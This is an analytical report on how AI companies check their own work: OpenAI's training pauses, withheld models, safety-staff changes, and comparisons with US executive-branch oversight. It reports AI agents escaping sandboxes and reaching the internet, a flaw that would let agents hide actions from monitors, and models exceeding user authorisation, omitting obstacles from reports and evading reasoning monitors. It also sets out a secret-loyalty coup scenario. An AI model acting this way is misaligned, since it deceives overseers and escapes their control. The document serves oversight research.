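Twenty-three days after that run restarted, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents discovered previously unknown flaws in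 open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company repaired the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

These findings are the best available evidence that a pause can be worthwhile, because the escape routes already existed while OpenAI was training its models. They also suggest that the August pause was too short or that OpenAI looked in the wrong places during it. OpenAI's account is more favourable in one respect, since it reports that the company found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

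That reassurance looks weaker given what outside reviewers found. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, reported on a trial review they had carried out inside OpenAI earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

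OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether its directors, its management or both ordered either pause. This matters most when a pause ends, because if executives alone decided to stop, they could also decide alone that the repairs were good enough. OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but didn't specify who had to be confident.

Both pauses also followed incidents that were embarrassing as well as dangerous. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and around the time of the September pause it disclosed that others had gone to US government websites without authorisation. After such news, executives have a reputational reason to stop, which makes the reviewers' job easier. The pauses show that OpenAI could interrupt its most valuable work at short notice, but they are weaker evidence that its reviewers could have secured a pause before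 an incident, on the strength of a warning alone.

### Models held back before anyone was harmed

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of whether checks hold under pressure. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had planned to release it in October, and a rival was preparing the largest stock-market listing in history. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would hold the model back. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on two points, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised, and it didn't report accurately enough on the work it had done. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that gives up less easily at an obstacle is also more likely to go round one it should respect. Compared with earlier models, GPT-6.1 was less likely to give up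 on a task and more likely to exceed its authorisation.

Staff seem to have started the process that led to the delay. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont) attributes it to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had voiced. It is not publicly known how those concerns led to the decision. Under OpenAI's rules, the Safety Advisory Group could have recommended the delay to management, or the Safety and Security Committee could have imposed it. The company had also just paused its training, and its executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, so it faced pressures beyond the test results.

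On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in its place. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz goes through the safety results OpenAI published with the new model. It scored about the same as the original GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning.

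Accurate reporting was one of the two points on which GPT-6.1 had failed. GPT-6.2 could be worse than GPT-6 in this respect and still much better than GPT-6.1, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard. Without the results for GPT-6.1, the model OpenAI withheld, outsiders can't tell whether seven weeks of work fixed the fault or the company simply became less willing to wait. OpenAI should have required the reviewers who stopped GPT-6.1, whoever they were, to sign a comparison of the two models before GPT-6.2 was released.

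Anthropic delayed its next model at an earlier stage, before training began. On 30 November its chief executive announced in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, would begin in January instead of November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

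The company has used the time to reassign staff and strengthen its security. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees are moving from teams that make its models more capable to safety-related projects. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, to make their weights harder to steal, and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects have continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

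A critic at Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since outsiders didn't see the original November date and won't see when training starts. This is a fair objection to most of the cases in this record, but the critic also supplies some corroboration for this one. Anthropic had told investors in its listing documents on 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. False statements to investors can lead to lawsuits, so the critic accepts that something in the schedule moved. METR's staff at Anthropic could remove most of the remaining doubt by confirming both dates, without revealing anything about how the model works.

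Amodei announced the delay, but it isn't public whether the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust had any part in it, so the announcement doesn't establish that an internal check worked. If the decision was his alone, he or a successor with the same powers could decide differently next year. Anthropic's rules, which it had rewritten in February, would have required this delay only if the company had a significant lead and a highly capable model.

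An earlier, longer delay may have done more competitive harm. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. If his estimate is right, this is the clearest case of a company losing ground in a race because it was cautious. But he made the estimate months later, in the company's defence, and outsiders can't easily measure how far ahead an unreleased model was.

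Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a further pause, on the general release of new advanced models. The pause was narrower than the headline suggests. Anthropic released updated Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches describes the pause as a hold on some newer models until the company improves the filters that detect misuse.

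According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Anthropic is also trying out a rule that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Alignment and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. The wait would serve as a review only if someone examined the model during that time and could extend the wait. With those additions, the rule would fill a gap in Anthropic's policy, which leaves some decisions about internal use until the next Risk Report.

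Meta's case is the hardest to assess. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he gave the delay as an example of companies acting responsibly without an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that companies have an incentive to do this because customers avoid models that misbehave and the law makes companies liable for harm. He named no reviewer or committee, and wrote in the full post, reprinted in ETV Bharat's Telugu edition, that Meta "just did it as part of our day-to-day work". He may be right about the incentives, but the delay is weak evidence for them, because a company whose model isn't yet good enough to compete can also describe a delay as safety work.

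Companies may soon withhold more models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises an Axios investigation of 24 November, based on interviews with more than two dozen people. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described unreleased models that were better at science and AI research than any on sale but harder to control. Some may never be released. The companies had discussed keeping future models internal or stopping the training of more advanced ones, but had adopted neither as a general policy.

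Keeping a model in the laboratory would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but Anthropic told Axios that doing so doesn't remove the risk. Reviewers would therefore need as much authority over internal use as over releases. The commercial reward for internal use is faster research, and no customer is waiting for a launch date.

### Changes to the people who do the checking

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, telling Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

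The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what to call them. Both describe separate leaders for areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and OpenAI adds that they all report to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin's original concern was that no single team now had an overview of all the areas, which would be serious if a model combined moderate abilities in several fields into one dangerous ability. OpenAI answers that Jain has that overview. One person can have it if the separate leaders pass on their doubts as well as their conclusions. The assessments continued at least in form, since in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and the ability to improve AI.

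OpenAI strengthened another check in September, when Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who once worked at the company, joined the board of its nonprofit and the Safety and Security Committee. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable.

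Christiano's appointment gives the committee a member who should be able to tell a good test of a model from a bad one. Because he considers the danger acute, he is also less likely to approve a release out of politeness. Within three weeks of his joining, OpenAI had paused training and held back GPT-6.1, but nothing public connects him with either decision. Christiano insists that he isn't endorsing OpenAI's practices by joining. He wants people to judge all AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, a standard that most of the decisions in this record don't yet meet.

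The dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn suggests the opposite, at least by their account. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, asked to see their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. About a week later the company dismissed all three.

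OpenAI says it dismissed the employees because an internal investigation found violations of "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and denies that it did so because they raised safety concerns. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the use of Signal, a messaging app the company hadn't approved, was not the only reason for the dismissals.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni reject this account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They deny being the source of the leak and argue that it damaged their own effort to get companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing his proposal. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. He and his colleagues write that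 the company was still working out its policies on such contacts at the time. Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help with that inquiry, also denies leaking anything.

Wang says that OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to it for recruiting, and she had asked for that access to be removed nearly a year earlier. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the reason for her dismissal unclear.

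Outsiders can't tell who is right because neither side has published the evidence. A company can have good reason to protect its designs and still apply its rules unfairly. For internal checks, the effect on employees who stayed may matter more than whether the three dismissals were justified. Korbak reports that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has a grievance and is reporting what others told him, but the fear would be reasonable if employees don't know which conversations could get them fired. The written rules the researchers requested on working with outside organisations would help even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them.

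They had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened. METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI engaged in November, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

### What the pauses cost

None of the companies has published an estimate of the revenue it lost by waiting. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", and Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Companies list even remote risks in warnings to investors, so this one shows that lost revenue is plausible but not how large the loss is.

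The delay is easier to measure. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have gone on sale in October, OpenAI's customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better model. When that model arrived, OpenAI could claim that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the price, according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI seems to have remained among the leading developers despite the delay.

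Suppose, for illustration, that the better model would have earned OpenAI an extra $300 million a month. The delay would have cost the company between $170 million and $470 million, or less if customers merely postponed their purchases. Even at $470 million, the delay would have been worthwhile if it had a 0.5 per cent chance of preventing $100 billion of damage, which is less than OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm. But OpenAI pays for the delay, while other people would suffer most of the damage, so an executive who looked only at the company's accounts could reasonably conclude that the delay was not worthwhile.

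Anthropic's six-week delay is more significant than it sounds. Amodei points out that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China, and half of a three-month lead over an American rival. METR also estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, losing six weeks of work means losing as much progress as twelve weeks would have produced a year earlier. Any loss of revenue would begin only when the model would have gone on sale, so it can't be observed yet.

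Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, which suggests that investors didn't regard it as a disaster. However, the shares had been volatile since their first day of trading, and an index provider was adding them to its indexes at that day's close, which obliged some funds to buy. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a little below the $1.4 trillion that Bloomberg had reported in September. AI stocks had fallen in general, so the pauses may not have caused the drop.

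All these figures probably understate how much a developer could lose from a serious check, because companies choose which pauses to make and are likely to choose those whose losses they can bear. No developer is known to have stopped for a year, lost its place to a less careful rival and accepted the result, so we don't know whether any of these checks would survive that kind of pressure.

The table lists the main cases by outcome. "Not public" means that the company hasn't said which body decided.

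| Pressure | Body | Action | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Check bypassed, hurried or reversed** | | | | |
| Race to launch GPT-4, 2022 | Microsoft; the joint safety board had not given approval | Tested the model on users in India | OpenAI's directors learned of it by chance | The New York Times; Hagey |
| Staff revolt and a pending share sale, November 2023 | OpenAI's board | Removed the chief executive | He returned within five days | TIME; OpenAI |
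| Launch date, May 2024 | OpenAI's testing team; who set the timetable is not public | Tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in a week | The release went ahead | The Washington Post |
| Competition, 2025 | Not public | Gave some testers days instead of months | Releases went ahead; OpenAI said testing was more efficient | Financial Times |
| Good results in user trials, April 2025 | Not public | Released a GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts | OpenAI withdrew it within days | OpenAI |
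| **Work stopped after an accident** | | | | |
| Hugging Face break-in, August 2026 | Not public | OpenAI paused some frontier training | The largest run restarted on 28 August | Heath; Axios |
| Model reached the internet, September 2026 | Not public | OpenAI paused work on its most capable models for 11 days | It found and repaired escape routes | The Straits Times; The Tribune |
| **Model held back before harm** | | | | |
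| Race for a more capable model, February to June 2026 | Not public | Anthropic held back Mythos | It probably lost part of its lead, by its own estimate | Tech Trenches |
| Competition, 2026 | Not public | Meta delayed Muse by several months | It released the model later | ETV Bharat |
| Planned October launch, September 2026 | Not public; the head of safety systems explained it | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November | CBS News; Mint |
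| Race and a new stock-market listing, November 2026 | Not public; the chief executive announced it | Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Training is due to start in January 2027 | Amodei; WPXI |
| **Change to the checkers, effect disputed** | | | | |
| Preparations for a listing, July 2026 | OpenAI's management | Divided catastrophic-risk work among several leaders | OpenAI denies disbanding the team | Constantin |
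| Search for a leak, autumn 2026 | OpenAI, after an investigation by its security team | Dismissed three safety researchers | The two sides disagree about the reasons | Hindustan Times; Korbak and colleagues |

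## How company checks compare with checks in the state

Most disputes over checks at AI companies have been about whether someone judged a risk correctly, but constitutions divide power mainly because people in office may use it for their own ends. *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay by Alexander Hamilton or, more probably, James Madison, defended the proposed American constitution on this ground. It argued that government needs controls because the people who run it are not angels. Each branch should therefore have the means and the motive to resist the others, and its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the other branches' members or setting their pay.

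Most checks inside AI companies would fail that test. OpenAI's leadership appoints its Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee. How much this matters depends on what the checks need to prevent.

### Preventing errors and preventing abuse

Reviewers checking for error can expect some cooperation, because an executive who wants to avoid a disaster has reason to show them the test results and listen to them, even if haste sometimes gets in the way. Reviewers checking for abuse may be dealing with an executive who is hiding something, so they need records that the executive can't alter and jobs that the executive can't take away. An advisory committee may therefore be a good defence against honest mistakes but useless against a chief executive who wants a model for an improper purpose.

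Briefly suspending a check does more harm when the check is meant to prevent abuse than when it is meant to catch mistakes. Suppose a company suspends a review during emergencies, for a total of ten days a year. If mistakes happen at a steady rate, about 3 per cent of them will escape review. But an executive who plans to misuse the company's models can wait for one of those days, or declare an emergency to create one, so the review may offer no protection against abuse.

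### How AI could make abuse easier

A chief executive can't do much without employees, and employees can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this limit. Even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might disobey. An AI workforce could instead be loyal to one person, who might also have sole use of AI systems better than any human at cyberattacks, weapons design or political strategy.

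In one published scenario, a coup begins inside a company. A chief executive replaces engineers with obedient AI systems, then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation passes the loyalty on. Eventually an army buys robots that run on the company's models, and the robots take part in the coup.

Every step in this scenario is speculative. Forethought published it in early 2025, and it requires AI far more capable than the systems of that time, as well as armies willing to trust that AI with weapons. The main experimental support is that researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models, which hide a goal until they can act on it. This shows that a model can have a hidden goal, but not that an executive could keep such a plot from colleagues, auditors and customers for years.

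An ordinary release committee would nevertheless be a poor defence against the early steps. If an executive had tampered with the training, the committee would be testing a model designed to pass. Forethought therefore recommends safeguards that restrict who can alter a model and make changes easier to detect:

- Different human teams control different stages of development, and several people review all the code.
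- Auditors search models for hidden aims, with access to the training data, the code and the history of changes to it.
- The company takes a digital fingerprint of a model's weights after training and keeps it in several safe places, so that later comparisons can reveal tampering.
- A test team tries to insert a secret loyalty or get hold of a model that has no safeguards.
- An independent board oversees the executives, and whistleblowers have secure channels and protection from retaliation.

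These measures have to restrain even the most senior executives, who may be able to demand whatever access they want. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could abolish many of them, but still expects them to help, partly because many people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Leaders also find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that imposes little burden. This matters particularly in a race, where an executive can plausibly complain that a three-month audit is too slow, but would struggle to say the same of a rule requiring a second person to approve changes to the training code.

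In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced models internally first, and perhaps never to sell some of them, so a company could gain a great deal of power before outsiders noticed. They recommend a board to oversee decisions about internal use, a team to monitor that use, and different levels of access for different staff. These measures would also catch mistakes, so a company that thinks a coup is far-fetched still has a reason to adopt them.

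### Checks inside the executive branch

A company's safety committee is more like some offices inside the executive branch than like a court or parliament, because it works for the leader whose actions it examines. The committee and these offices both have difficulty restraining a superior. Katyal (2006), in *Internal Separation of Powers*, proposed strengthening these offices because he thought Congress had largely stopped checking the president after the attacks of September 2001.

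His first proposal is to make agencies with different missions consult each other before important decisions. He cites President Franklin Roosevelt, who deliberately gave officials overlapping jobs and so heard about problems from several people. Dwight Eisenhower, who preferred clearer reporting lines, was typically the last person in his office to learn the details. Two presidents are weak evidence, but the comparison is a useful warning to a chief executive who hears about safety from only one person.

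Katyal also wants to protect officials who disagree. The State Department created a Dissent Channel in 1971, after Secretary of State William Rogers decided that he wasn't hearing contrary views. Officers can use it to challenge their ambassador's position, and the department must usually acknowledge a message within two days and give a substantive reply within two months. All 22 mid-level officers who won an award for dissent between 1968 and 1992 later rose to senior rank. However, the award went to dissenters whom the service admired, so their careers are weak evidence of how other dissenters fared.

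Katyal's most original proposal is to have a separate Director of Adjudication settle disputes between agencies over what the law allows. That job belongs to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which also gives the president legal advice and is run by political appointees. The director would serve a four-year term that overlapped two presidential terms and could be dismissed only for cause. The president could overrule the director but would have to report doing so to Congress.

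The checks in place at the time had failed badly. White House officials planning military trials for terrorism suspects kept the final details from the national security adviser and the secretary of state. John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, wrote that the Geneva Conventions did not protect certain prisoners. The State Department's legal adviser disagreed strongly, but there was no neutral official to decide between them, and the president adopted Yoo's view.

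Elena Kagan, then a legal scholar, defended presidential control of federal agencies as a cure for bureaucratic inertia, and a chief executive could defend control over a slow safety committee in the same way. Katyal replies that Kagan's argument depends on the public being able to see what the president does, which it often can't in foreign affairs. Outsiders can see even less of how an AI company uses an unreleased model. Katyal adds that career officials take a longer view than a president who will soon leave office. An executive preparing to sell shares may also think short-term.

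The weak point in Katyal's plan is Congress. *Political Checks on a Politicized Presidency*, a reply in the same journal, summarises him as telling readers not to count on Congress or the courts, yet his plan would send reports of presidential overrides to Congress. Katyal admits that a Congress controlled by the president's party might ignore the reports, and suggests letting the minority party hold its own hearings.

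### The surveillance programme in March 2004

After September 2001, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain communications without court warrants. The NSA also collected internet metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) in bulk. Bush renewed the programme roughly every 45 days, and each time the attorney general certified that it was lawful, relying on legal opinions by John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer.

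Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Office of Legal Counsel in late 2003, thought those opinions were seriously flawed. At his request, the White House agreed in January 2004 to let the new deputy attorney general, James Comey, learn about the programme. According to the *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program*, Comey came to share Goldsmith's concerns. Yoo's reasoning particularly troubled both men because it meant ignoring an act of Congress without fully notifying Congress.

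When the programme came up for renewal in March, Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital and Comey was acting in his place. Comey refused to certify it. Two senior White House officials went to the hospital to ask for Ashcroft's signature, and he refused too. On 11 March the president renewed the programme anyway, with the White House counsel signing in place of the attorney general.

Federal Times' *Declassified* reports that these events brought several senior officials at the Justice Department and the FBI close to resigning. On 19 March the president withdrew the authority to collect bulk internet metadata. The NSA stopped a week later, according to a draft report by its inspector general, quoted in emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal* (2013). The government immediately began trying to restart the collection under an order from the Foreign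 Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that reviews such requests. The collection resumed, so the lasting effect of the refusal was to bring in an outside judge.

Comey could refuse because permission for the programme kept expiring. If the first approval in 2001 had been permanent, the officials who found the flaws could have written a memo, but nobody would have needed their signature. An AI company could similarly let permission to use a powerful model internally expire every few weeks unless a reviewer renewed it.

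There was also no publicity when the override failed, because the programme was still secret. The president gave way when he faced losing senior officials whose resignations would have been hard to explain in an election year. Katyal expects a duty to report overrides to restrain presidents, but the threat of resignations seems to have had more effect here. Such threats are a less dependable protection because they require several important people to be willing to leave at once.

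The check also worked only after the programme had run for more than two years. The White House decided who could know about the programme, so the lawyers most likely to object could not do so earlier. OpenAI's directors were in a similar position when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. Reviewers should therefore have the right to see a project without being invited by the people running it.

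Years later, five inspectors general, who audit and investigate government agencies, reviewed the programme more fully because Congress had passed a law requiring it, according to the preface to their joint report (Inspectors General, 2009). They interviewed more than 200 people, but Ashcroft, Yoo and two other former officials refused to speak to them, according to Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009). The public got part of the report's classified version only after The New York Times sued, as the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) later announced.

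The review also gave a rough idea of how much harm stopping the programme might have done. According to Speaker Pelosi's *IGs Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program*, most of the intelligence officials interviewed "had difficulty citing specific instances" in which it had contributed to successes against terrorists. The programme may still have helped in ways nobody could trace. But in 2004 its defenders had presented it as vital, and officials who accepted that claim without asking for examples would have had little reason to object.

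### The removal of the inspectors general in January 2025

Inspectors general have stronger legal protection than most reviewers. The Inspector General Act of 1978 created offices for them inside federal agencies. Since a 2022 amendment, the president has had to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons before removing one. On 24 January 2025, President Trump removed about 17 of them by email without giving that notice, citing "changing priorities".

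Eight of the removed inspectors general sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled in *Storch v. Hegseth* that the removals had broken the law. She declined to reinstate the inspectors general, partly because the president could give 30 days' notice and remove them again.

No race or emergency forced the president to act so quickly. The case shows how a check's legal protection can fare when the person being checked wants the check removed. The protection did not delay the dismissals, and the court's ruling eight months later did not reinstate the plaintiffs. The offices continued under acting heads, so an outsider looking only at an organisation chart would have seen little change.

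In 2004 the White House wanted a signature from the officials who were threatening to resign. An inspector general mostly reports on what an agency has already done, so a president loses nothing immediately by removing one. This difference makes it hard to conclude from the two cases that the threat of resignation protects a check better than a statute does.

A more specific lesson for companies is to decide in advance what happens if someone breaks the rule protecting a reviewer. Suppose Anthropic's chief executive dismissed the Responsible Scaling Officer for refusing to approve a Risk Report. A chief executive who could appoint a replacement the next day could get around the check this way. But if the report had to stay unapproved until independent directors chose a successor, the dismissal would only delay the decision.

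### Companies and governments side by side

The table compares typical checks inside a leading AI company with checks inside the executive branch of the US government, mainly inspectors general.

| Feature | Inside an AI company | Inside the US executive branch |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Mostly policies that the company can rewrite; some of OpenAI's terms come from an agreement with two attorneys general | Acts of Congress for inspectors general; executive orders and custom for some other offices |
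| Appointment and removal | Executives or directors; Anthropic's policy has no rule for its Responsible Scaling Officer | The president appoints the most senior inspectors general with the Senate's consent, and must give Congress notice and reasons before removing one |
| Budget | Management or the board decides | Congress votes the money |
| Access to information | Whatever company policy and executives allow | A legal right to agency records and the power to subpoena documents; former officials may still refuse interviews |
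| Publicity | The company chooses, within the limits of disclosure laws | Regular reports to Congress, with secrets removed from public versions |
| Enforcement | Some bodies can withhold an approval; others only advise | Inspectors general recommend; courts can find that a removal was illegal without reversing it |
| Public's power to replace those in charge | None directly; shareholders elect some directors | Voters can replace the president and members of Congress |

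The government's checks are stronger in almost every row of the table, especially on access to information, where an inspector general doesn't have to persuade an agency that a document is relevant. The advantage is smaller on removal, because leaders in both companies and government can usually remove the reviewer, and the main difference is how much they have to explain the decision.

The legal basis of a check matters more than the table shows. Forethought notes that internal company policies are easier to establish than laws and also easier to remove. A company can fix a useless safety committee in a month, whereas Congress might take years to repair a badly designed office. That flexibility is useful while nobody knows which tests are reliable, but it also lets an executive weaken a check when it becomes inconvenient.

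### What restrains a company from outside

Companies face pressures that governments largely do not. Employees can resign and join a rival within weeks, customers can switch suppliers, investors can sell their shares, and courts can enforce the law against the company. These pressures are a reason to accept weaker internal checks in a company than in a state, provided that the pressures discourage the conduct the checks are meant to prevent.

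Employees, investors and customers don't always support a company's internal checks. In 2023, a staff revolt at OpenAI restored the executive whom the board had removed. Employees who own shares may lose money if a reviewer delays a release, and investors may want a faster launch more than a safer one. Customers can judge the products they use, but they know little about models that the company uses only internally.

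Employees' ability to leave is a valuable check while their skills are scarce, because a company can't easily replace its best researchers. Forethought expects AI to erode this advantage, and it wants staff to keep influence over AI development even after a company could replace them. A company that relies on people's willingness to resign should therefore put stronger formal checks in place before it automates their jobs.

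A more durable difference is that companies are subject to law enforced from outside. If a company's executives commit a crime, police and courts can act against them, and the company cannot lawfully resist by force. A government that abuses its power controls the police and the army itself. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) considers abuse of AI in government a distinct problem for this reason and because of the state's size. It notes that some South Korean commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024, which probably prevented something worse. AI systems that replaced such commanders might obey similar orders.

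### Whether a state-run AI project would be better checked

Some people have called for the US government to take over development of the most advanced AI and run it as a single project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) sets out how to make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether it would be wise.

One proposal would have Congress give a board of technical experts the legal authority to decide whether an AI project could train a larger model or use a new one internally. The project's technical teams would have to present a safety case before and after the first long stage of training, before internal use, and before the model gained access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

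That rule would be stricter than Anthropic's, under which internal use can begin before the next Risk Report, and stricter than some government precedents. Four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the first atomic bomb, but they weren't full members and their recommendations weren't binding. Today the US Energy Department must answer the recommendations of the independent board that oversees safety at its nuclear weapons facilities, but it doesn't have to accept them.

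Hastings-Woodhouse would also let junior technical staff halt a training run. They would have to justify the halt to the internal audit and risk monitoring teams, perhaps within the hour, and more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. She recognises that a saboteur could misuse this power, and offers a weaker version in which staff request a pause and the same teams decide quickly. For other disagreements, she proposes a panel from outside the employee's chain of command, with a representative to speak for anyone who wants to remain anonymous. The panel would go further than the State Department's Dissent Channel, which guarantees a reply but not a decision.

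A single project would have a clear advantage over competing companies because it could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful American developer would carry on. But it would still be racing other countries. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that fear of an adversary could tempt the project to tolerate a risk of catastrophe when its tests were inconclusive. The pressure might even increase, because the officials running the project would also be responsible for national defence.

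Her proposal largely leaves out the concentration of power, which is Forethought's main objection to a single project. With only one project, no other developer would be advanced enough to check its models for secret loyalties, and the army would depend on one supplier. Forethought acknowledges that centralisation could ease the race, allow more spending on safety and make theft harder, but it would still avoid a single project unless other dangers made one necessary. If the government did create one, Forethought would want several organisations to sell access to its models, and legislators and courts to oversee it.

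A state project with a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse describes could catch mistakes better than today's companies do. It would probably be worse at preventing abuse, because the people with the most powerful AI would also command the police and the army. Much would depend on whether the president could remove board members. She suggests a special inspector general to audit the project, but in the month she published the idea, a court declined to reinstate inspectors general whom the president had illegally removed. Congress would therefore need to specify that the project could not continue past the next checkpoint if the president unlawfully removed a board member or the auditor.

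It would be better to settle these details in advance. Forethought expects a government to design this kind of project in response to a crisis, when officials would probably use whatever plan already existed.

### What a company can borrow

Separating legal advice from judgment is the easiest of Katyal's ideas to apply to a company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions and also interprets the policy that governs them, much as the Office of Legal Counsel both advises and decides. The company could have someone who takes no part in releases interpret the policy, and let any reviewer or director ask that person questions. This would be especially useful for the "major role" test, which determines whether the board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report.

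His rule on overrides would also suit a company. A chief executive could overrule a safety committee, but would have to tell the independent directors and any embedded evaluator within a day and give reasons. Following the rule would take almost no time, so competitive pressure would be a poor reason to ignore it. But it would do little good if the directors were loyal to the chief executive, as a Congress controlled by the president's party can be to the president.

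Madison also feared that a weak official with an absolute veto would be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones, a worry that applies to safety officers too. He suggested instead an alliance between the weaker branch of government and the weaker part of the stronger branch. In a company, the safety officer could have the right to take a disputed decision to the independent directors. The officer and directors could then delay it together, so the officer would not have to defy the chief executive alone.

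In Federalist No. 51, James Madison warned that a body independent of the people it protects is "but a precarious security", because it may side with the wrong party or turn against everyone. According to Anthropic's 2023 description of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. This shields them from investors but leaves the public no way to replace them if they become careless. Regularly publishing the Trust's votes would at least help outsiders notice carelessness, without making the trustees dependent on management.

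In a democracy, some politicians want the president's job and gain by exposing the president's mistakes. No internal rule can give a company this kind of opposition. Directors rarely gain by embarrassing their chief executive. Rival companies would gain, but they don't have access to the evidence. An embedded evaluator may have access but has no vote. Only the law can give outsiders who would suffer from a company's decisions any power over who makes those decisions.
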